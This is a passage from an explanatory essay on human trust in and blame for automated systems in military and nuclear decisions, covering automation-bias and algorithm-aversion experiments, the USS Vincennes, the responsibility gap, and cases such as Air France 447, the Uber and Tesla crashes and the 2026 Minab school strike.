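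Hawley had been recommending more training for decades, so he had good reason to emphasise it. But the Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. A more sceptical crew isn't a complete answer, though. Kahn and colleagues say the Navy taught sailors using Aegis, a comparable system, to rely on their own judgement, yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misread correct data from Aegis and shot down an Iranian airliner.

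### Would a supervisor make automatic launch safe?

Fear of complacency seems to have had little influence on armed forces' attitudes in advance. The US Army had Hawley's warning for 11 years and still made Patriot more automatic. This fear is therefore a better reason for refusing to automate nuclear launch than an explanation of why officers refuse.

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to lose vigilance, which is a strong reason to oppose a launcher that fires unless somebody stops it. A nuclear power that automated most of the process but kept a veto would be relying on the quality its supervisors are least likely to have. Bainbridge's rule was that engineers should not build a process at all if its failures develop within seconds, a reliable automatic response is impossible, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

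Requiring a person's approval protects against inattention but not against misplaced trust in the machine, as the Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado showed. The same is true of the present nuclear arrangements, because refusing to automate the launch does not keep the people who assess a warning sceptical of it.

Better warning software could even make the officers' job harder. As a rough illustration, suppose that a warning system gives one serious false alarm a year and that officers fail to recognise 18 per cent of them, the share of failures that people missed in the 1993 experiment when the automation kept changing. The officers would be fooled about once every five and a half years. Now suppose that engineers halve the number of false alarms, but the officers become so used to a steady machine that they miss 67 per cent. They would be fooled about once every three years.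 Engineers would have to cut false alarms to just over a quarter of the original number to make up for the lost vigilance. These figures are not predictions, because the experiment compared steady automation with changing automation, rather than good software with better software. Real warnings also pass through several groups of people, who may not all make the same mistake.

Warning crews have some advantages over Patriot crews. They regularly practise detection on real rockets, and they can compare displays with colleagues at other command posts, as officers did in 1980. Hawley lists nuclear submarines among the few organisations that stay wary of rare failures for years at a time, so armed forces can evidently create such habits, at least on a small scale and with great effort.

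Crews get no practice at recognising a real nuclear attack, and realistic exercises are the obvious substitute. The most convincing exercise would put a simulated attack on the live screens without telling the crew. Commanders have good reason not to try this, because a training tape set off a real alert in 1979.

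## Do people trust machine advice too much or too little?

People do both, depending on the situation. In one experiment, students obeyed a computer's false instructions about two times in three, although gauges on the same screen showed that the instructions were wrong. This is called automation bias. In another experiment, people who could earn money from accurate forecasts preferred their own to a statistical model's, even after watching the model beat them. This is called algorithm aversion. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the students were busy and checking the computer took effort, while the forecasters had just seen the model's mistakes and only had to decide whose forecasts to bet on.

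### Obeying a false instruction

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment with the gauges in 1999. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

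The flights contained 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed these six 41 per cent of the time, while students without it missed them 3 per cent of the time, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). At six other events the aid gave a false instruction, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time.

These students underrated the aid's reliability but still relied on it when they shouldn't have. It correctly announced 94 per cent of events, while their average guess was 81 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

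The aid nevertheless improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for the others. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless the errors it caused were nearly twice as bad as those it prevented. A false report of a nuclear attack, unlike a missed waypoint, could easily be that much worse than most of the mistakes that warning software prevents.

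Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 more students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify each instruction, and adding the word "Verify" to the on-screen instructions made no difference to either kind of error. Students who were taught about automation bias obeyed an average of 2.6 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The results for the pairs suggest that two people can share a mistake if both rely on the same computer. They don't show that two-officer launch crews fail in this way, because the pairs were students and the second member also had arithmetic to do.

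Another of Skitka's studies suggests why people obeyed. Seventy students imagined that they were flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Skitka told them how often the computer and the gauges were right, and varied the figures. The students generally went with whichever was more reliable, and had no overall preference for the computer. She concluded that people in the simulator had probably acted without looking at the gauges, rather than looking and dismissing them. Stating the reliability of each source would be a simple remedy, but nobody has reliable figures for warnings of a nuclear war.

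Experienced pilots made the same mistake in a simulator that resembled a Boeing 747-400. Almost all shut down an engine after a false fire warning, Aviation Today reports. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People therefore do not reliably respond to a machine's advice in the way they say they would.

Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that the word "over-reliance" can cover several causes, and that more training, the usual remedy, does not address them all. For example, a pilot who never looked at the other gauges needs different help from one who looked but misunderstood them.

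### Abandoning a better forecaster

Statistical formulas usually predict human behaviour better than experts do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite a review of 136 studies in which the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They wanted to know why people so often ignore the formulas.

In their first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They had to predict how well real students had done, using test scores, work experience and other details from their applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. First, some participants practised on 15 students and saw how accurate their predictions were, some saw the model's results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast that was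 close enough.

Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they had. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in five studies with nearly 2,400 people in all. In one of them, the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also found that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

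People who had not seen the model make mistakes were more willing to use it, so the study does not show a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complain that other writers cite the study as if it did. In their own experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The exception was experienced forecasters, including some who worked in national security, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did and made less accurate estimates as a result.

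In a later set of three studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. This is a little worrying in a command post, because a leader who could make small changes to a plan that software recommended might accept the plan more readily without being any better able to tell whether it was right.

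### Machines and moral decisions

People may object to machines for different reasons when the task is a moral decision with lives at stake rather than a forecast of a student's grades. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran nine studies that asked people about machines making life-and-death or otherwise morally serious choices in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants generally preferred that a human decide. Their main reason seemed to be that a machine can't fully think or feel.

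Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a machine that had made no errors, even when they read that its decision had turned out well. Dietvorst's forecasters, by contrast, lost faith in a model because they had seen it make errors. Bigman and Gray also tried limiting the machine to giving advice and making it seem more capable of feeling or more expert. Some of these changes weakened the objection, but none easily removed it.

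This experiment is the closest of the three to the nuclear question, and it may help explain why armed forces more readily accept software that advises a commander than software that fires weapons. However, the participants judged invented stories about decisions that did not affect them. They answered without time pressure, as the pilots did when they filled in the questionnaire about the false fire warning.

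### Friend or enemy?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) extended the research to a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times. They then completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

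After answering, most participants received advice that the experimenters said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were also told whether the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still in training. They could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. Those with a modest background in the subject did so 25 per cent of the time, and those with the most did so 16 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Someone who has used a translation program and read a few articles may think they know what AI can do without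 knowing where it fails.

The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it may appear, because it includes changes of answer after both right and wrong advice. Someone who corrects a mistake after good advice is using the machine properly. The upper end of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

Many participants were also close to guessing. The average score was 2.65 out of five in the practice rounds, when tossing a coin would give 2.5. A person who can't do a task has good reason to take advice from a well-tested adviser. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

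### The cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with civilians from the earlier survey. The 236 cadets took the same test in May 2025, and the comparison group was the 702 survey participants aged 25 or under who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

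Those percentages include rounds in which the AI's advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. When the researchers analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. Both rates are about twice the earlier percentages, but cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, so they had less need of advice. But the difference in following wrong advice remained when the researchers took practice scores into account. Cadets also responded more sensibly to what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested extensively, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The civilians paid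 almost no attention to the testing.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets failed to adopt correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups showed much more algorithm aversion than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful. They describe the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have had AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet's first answer. The table of results has 516.

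If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept his answer would count as having rejected the advice. About half the advice was correct, so a cadet who was always right and never changed an answer would appear averse to the algorithm in about 50 per cent of trials. The figures of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent may mostly reflect people who had no reason to change their minds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that even people who kept their answers when the advice contradicted them may have done so because they were confident.

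There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI chatbots. Fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey. The cadets were students in their early twenties, judging pictures of aircraft for a small amount of course credit, and senior commanders may behave differently. The experiment gives some support to the idea that military education can reduce automation bias, but it can't separate the effect of education from the effect of what kind of person goes to West Point.

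Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow published a survey of American cadets in 2024, and Lushenko followed it in 2025 with an experiment on trust in AI within the US military. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. Similarly, the West Point cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers. Slightly more of the cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while clearly more of the civilians agreed than disagreed.

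### The USS *Vincennes*

Writers on military AI often use the USS *Vincennes* as an example of people rejecting a machine that was right. On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

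In their 2024 comparison of Aegis and Patriot, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The ship's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and that its transponder was sending the kind of code airliners use. But military aircraft can send that kind of code too, and Aegis did not label the aircraft an airliner, so the crew had to work out what it was.

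The flight had left 27 minutes late, and a crewman who looked for it in a list of airline schedules missed it. An operator then reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The investigators thought his equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had left it querying that area after the airliner had flown on. From then on, officers believed they were facing an F-14. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship, while their display showed it climbing.

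The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, and an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. Fogarty's team concluded that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The team wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his ship's system.

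Rogers believed his officers, who seem to have misread the altitude on the display or not looked at it. There is no sign that anyone considered the displayed altitude and decided that the computer was wrong, so the crew's mistake was not quite algorithm aversion. The error about the F-14 began when a man accepted an electronic reading without questioning it.

The system's design made these mistakes easier. Altitude appeared as a number on small consoles but not on the large screens that the senior officers watched. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into showing on those screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The computers had also given the airliner a new track number during the encounter, and its old number had gone to an American aircraft far away. Some later analysts suspect that someone checked the old number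 and saw the American aircraft descending.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, had less sophisticated equipment but correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat. He was under less pressure, since his ship was not fighting the gunboats.

The United States expressed regret but maintained that Rogers had acted in self-defence, and the Navy did not discipline anyone. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command, which caused lasting anger in Iran, where many people believed the attack was deliberate. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. The Navy also began a research programme on how crews make decisions under stress, partly to design displays that would help them.

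### Is refusing to delegate a launch algorithm aversion?

The evidence suggests people are most likely to follow a machine's bad advice when they are busy, when checking takes effort, and when they doubt their own ability. A long record of reliability makes this worse, as the Patriot crews found. People are more likely to reject good advice if they have seen the machine make a mistake, if they are experts, or if the decision seems to be a moral one. Someone who already believes he is under attack may not take in the advice at all.

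Several of these conditions could occur together in a nuclear crisis. A warning officer with a crowded screen and two minutes to decide might accept a false alarm because he had no time to check it against other evidence. A president who remembered an earlier false alarm might dismiss a correct warning. Training everyone to trust machines less, or more, would correct some of these mistakes and make others worse.

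Whether a person trusts a machine too much also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that software recommends an immediate launch and has a probability p of being right. If the attack is real, launching at once instead of waiting brings a benefit B. If it isn't, launching brings a loss C. Following the advice makes sense only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Even if software is right 999 times in 1,000, a leader should still wait if a mistaken launch would be more than 999 times as bad as the harm from waiting. That might well be true for a country whose submarines would survive the attack. A leader could therefore believe the software was far more accurate than he was and still have good reason not to follow it.

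In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the model outperformed people in every study, so rejecting it was algorithm aversion. No one has a comparable result for a launch decision. Researchers can score a forecast of a business student's success against what actually happened, but even with complete information, people would disagree about whether and how a leader should retaliate. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* says that full automation often suits rigid tasks with a low probability of failure, but a launch decision is not such a task.

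For now, refusing to let a machine decide whether to launch is not algorithm aversion in the psychologists' sense. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that many people would still refuse even if engineers somehow proved that a machine decided better. That would not necessarily be a mistake, because someone who thinks that only a person should decide to kill millions of people is making a claim about who has the right to decide. Showing that a machine makes fewer errors would not refute that claim.

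Algorithm aversion could be a fairer criticism of people who reject warning software, which engineers can test on real rocket launches. If a program recognised missiles better than officers did, and the officers stopped using it after one false alarm, they would be making the same mistake as the forecasters who gave up on the better model.

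## Whom do people blame when a machine errs?

People usually blame a person, often the one nearest the machine when it failed. They also blame manufacturers and commanders, and in some experiments they blame the machine itself. The wish to have someone to blame probably adds to the reluctance to automate a nuclear launch. But this explanation is weaker than it seems, because officials can also use a machine to escape blame, and an all-out nuclear war might leave no one alive to assign it.

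### What blame does

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was coming and that this was not a drill. An officer at the state's emergency agency had sent it during an exercise, and said afterwards that he had believed the attack was real. The software used the same confirmation prompt for live alerts and tests, and nobody else had to approve the message. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. It later fired the officer, and its head resigned.

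Blaming the officer gave frightened people some redress and warned his colleagues to be careful. The agency head's resignation showed the public that somebody had been in charge. Blaming the officer probably did little to prevent a repeat, because an officer who thinks missiles are coming won't worry about losing his job. The agency also began to require two people to approve an alert, which seems a much better safeguard.

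Redress seems to matter more to people than deterrence does, even if they say otherwise. In *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson had people choose sentences for invented crimes. Deterring a crime that is hard to detect requires a heavier sentence, since few offenders will be caught. The participants approved of deterrence as a principle, but their sentences depended on how bad the crime was and hardly at all on how hard it was to detect.

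When a machine's error kills someone, engineers can repair the machine or scrap it. That may prevent more accidents than a prison sentence would, but few bereaved families would feel that anyone had answered for the death. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for this situation, in which people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves to be punished.

### The responsibility gap

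Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they control it. An operator who ignores the instructions is at fault for the harm that results, and the manufacturer is at fault if the machine does harm even when used as instructed. Matthias argued that this no longer works when a machine learns from experience and keeps changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, so blaming either would be unfair, and the machine itself can't bear blame. Society must then either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

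In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a person had done this, a court could try him for a war crime, but Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the aircraft's decision. The programmers didn't choose the target, and they might have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong one. The commander who sent it couldn't control its choice either. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each wrongful death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

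The main reply is that the commander and the designers are still responsible for their own decisions. Under international law, a commander must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and deploying a weapon whose behaviour he can't predict may itself be reckless. Marcus Schulzke (2013) argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* that armies already divide responsibility among the people who set the rules, issue the orders and carry them out, and could do the same with autonomous weapons.

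This reply works well when someone was reckless. It works less well if the designers tested a weapon thoroughly, the commander used it as intended, and it still did something terrible that nobody foresaw. One could call that an accident, as people do when a sound tyre bursts on a car. Sparrow would not accept this, because he thinks killing in war needs a stronger justification than driving does. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether someone must be to blame for every wrongful death in war than about machines.

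Danaher later suggested that a responsibility gap could sometimes be welcome. When a choice is tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody, delegating it to a machine may relieve people of part of the burden. He had in mind choices such as how to ration medical treatment, and he did not think people should always delegate them. A president deciding whether to retaliate might also be tempted to delegate.

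The responsibility gap would probably be narrow for a nuclear launcher, because many people could be held responsible for its mistake if they were still alive. Perimeter followed a fixed checklist, so its designers and whoever switched it on knew under what conditions it would launch. Software that had learned its own rules would be closer to the machine Matthias described. But nobody can test a launcher against real attacks, and an official who knew this and still connected one to missiles could hardly call its mistake unforeseeable.

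### The moral crumple zone

When a machine errs, people often find someone to blame, although philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the human operator, even if he had little control over what happened. She compared the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

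One of her two main cases was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. The operators thought a stuck-open relief valve had closed, because an indicator light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes. Her other case came from aviation, where the law has long held pilots responsible for what an autopilot does. In 1949, after an Army plane under automatic control had collided with a private one, a federal court in Ohio ruled that the Army crew still had to keep a constant lookout.

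The aviation case was Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched off the protection that normally prevents a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest a few minutes earlier. One of the two co-pilots pulled back on his stick, and the aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

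The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The co-pilot kept pulling the nose up for most of the fall. His colleague couldn't feel this, because the two sticks on an Airbus are not linked. A stall warning sounded for nearly a minute, then stopped when the aircraft slowed further, because the designers had made the computer discard readings at very low speeds. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

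French accident investigators found in 2012 that the crew had mishandled the sensor problem and put the aircraft into a stall, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. The investigators also criticised the training, which had not prepared pilots to fly manually at that height without reliable airspeed. Elish thought that much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors and overlooked the automation that had left them unprepared. Bainbridge had predicted this loss of skill in 1983.

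The French courts took 17 years to decide how much Airbus and Air France were to blame for the crash, and the case may not be over. To convict them of manslaughter, prosecutors had to show both that the companies had been negligent and that the negligence had caused the crash. In 2023 a Paris court found that the companies had made mistakes but acquitted them, because it could not be sure the mistakes had caused the deaths. Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at that trial, but then appealed against it.

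On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The companies had known of earlier trouble with the airspeed tubes, and the appeal court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The ruling goes further than Elish, who wanted the blame shared more fairly but did not claim the pilots had played no part. Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court.

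Each company must pay the maximum fine of €225,000, which CNA equates to a few minutes of the company's revenue. A fine that small can't deter a large company, except by harming its reputation. But the president of the victims' association, whose son died in the crash, said that justice had "absolutely been done". The verdict seems to have mattered far more to her than the fine.

### Two deaths on the road

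American courts have faced the same question about cars and have reached different answers. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise. The police said her phone was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

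The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and each time it started predicting her path from scratch. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing. They had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself, and some months earlier had cut the number of supervisors in each car from two to one.

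The NTSB's account of the cause began with Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber for poor safety planning, weak oversight of the supervisors and a lack of measures against automation complacency. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within days of her death.

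Vasquez fits Elish's description closely, though not perfectly. She had a simple duty and apparently neglected it, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had designed her job, and people are bad at supervising a car that nearly always drives well.

A Florida jury divided the blame differently in 2025. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which assists with steering and speed but requires the driver to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car, travelling at about 60 miles an hour, went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which prevented the car from braking by itself.

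The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible for the crash and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed nearly $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla's total of about $243 million was almost twice the value of the victims' losses, even though the jurors had put most of the blame on McGee. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed.

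The two cases differ too much to show a steady move away from blaming the driver. A criminal court decides whether a particular person committed a crime, while a civil jury can divide fault by percentages. Tesla also sold its system to ordinary drivers under a name that may have encouraged them to expect too much, whereas Uber had trained Vasquez, its employee, to watch the road.

### How people share out blame in experiments

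In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge invented accidents of this kind. In each story, a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver steered, and the second could override them. Either could be a person or a machine, so some stories resembled the Tempe car, with a human watching software, and in others software watched a human. The researchers also varied who made the mistake. In some stories the main driver erred and the second did nothing, and in others the main driver was driving well until the second wrongly intervened.

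If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient with the makers of faulty cars, and thought national safety rules might be necessary. The Florida jury did assign the carmaker the smaller share of the blame, but the damages it awarded were not lenient.

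In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz asked participants to judge a decision about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk. Cancelling the strike would protect the child but might allow a terrorist attack. Senior officers had approved the strike, and the decision then fell to a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone. More than 80 per cent of participants said the missile should be launched, whichever of the three was deciding.

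People, however, blamed the human pilot much more for cancelling than for launching, and the choice made less difference to how they judged the machines. Malle and colleagues attribute this to the chain of command. People saw the pilot as part of it, so his superiors' approval excused him if he launched and counted against him if he refused. They did not think of a machine as having superiors in the same way. Officers who expect to be judged this way could be less likely to question an order, for fear of blame.

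Only 72 per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI system, and only 51 per cent about the autonomous drone. The researchers left the others out of the comparison. These may have been the people who thought that blaming a machine made no sense, so the comparison omits many of those who matter most to the argument about a responsibility gap.

Two surveys about autonomous weapons differ on how much people blame the humans in charge. In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, James Igoe Walsh (2015) found that when an autonomous weapon caused a bad outcome, Americans still held political and military leaders responsible, along with the weapon's designers and programmers. For *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about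 the surrendering soldiers. Many participants were willing to hold the machine itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who had used it.

These results fit together better if blame depends on whether the human had a chance to prevent the harm. The supervisor in Awad's stories could have stopped the car and failed to, so the machine's mistake did little to excuse him. The commander in Sparrow's story had no such chance. If that is the reason, a commander might escape some blame by removing people from control of the weapon, and a junior officer kept on to supervise it would be very exposed to blame. Walsh's result is harder to explain this way, although people can hold leaders responsible in general and still blame them less than if the leaders had chosen the target themselves. All the participants were judging short stories about strangers. After a real disaster, people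 have months to argue about who is to blame, and powerful institutions join in.

### The school at Minab

Many people first suspected that a machine was to blame when an American missile strike destroyed a school in Iran in 2026. The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which some reports treat as the total death toll and others as the number of children killed.

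People had reason to suspect AI. The American military was choosing targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data, and uses Anthropic's language model Claude. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the system helped planners identify the most important targets and select the weapons. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also been arguing publicly over military uses of AI. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats sent a letter, quoted by Air Force Times, asking whether AI had identified the school as a target. Investigators looked into the same possibility, according to The New York Times (2026).

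Six days after the letter, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a different explanation from former officers and people familiar with the bombing. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. The base was probably on a target list that American analysts had built up over decades, and they had failed to notice or record that part of it had become a school. The school's walls and separate entrance were visible in satellite pictures, and Reuters found the school in an ordinary business directory. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error. That may be true of a system that had searched the internet and compared old pictures with new ones, but the software in use did not prevent the strike.

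Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. According to NDTV's retelling, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, analysts had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification went into Maven, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected the software to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denied that its software was at fault and said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

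People had also removed other checks. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian deaths by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site, though the rules did not require them to. The officials described a series of avoidable lapses rather than one decisive error, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

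Another report weakens the explanation that staff simply trusted the machine too much. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The two accounts could both be correct. Officers had more than 1,000 targets to strike in the first 24 hours, so they might have dismissed a routine reminder that a file was old and still assumed that the software would detect anything seriously wrong.

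NDTV's headline says that an AI "kill chain" was behind the Minab school strike, which goes beyond the evidence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* is more careful, and notes that no available reporting establishes that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. The evidence so far suggests that people misclassified the site, software quickly passed the mistake along, and people who could have caught it did not. Nearly all of this evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have been protecting themselves or their colleagues.

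In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission held the United States responsible. It found that the school building was the intended point of impact and saw "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission is not a court, and the American government rejected its findings. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

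The Pentagon has not published its own conclusions. Egypt Independent reports that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the delay since then on failures that went back years and needed further study. In mid-October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the report until after the elections. Both houses of Congress were considering measures to force its release.

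The decisive mistake at Minab was an ordinary one in a database, so the case does not really show a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. It is closer to what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems responsible for it. Large organisations had this problem long before they had AI. The software at Minab added one more contributor and made blame easier to shift, since staff could say they had relied on Palantir's product and Palantir could say that the data belonged to the government.

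### Blame as a reason to refuse and a reason to delegate

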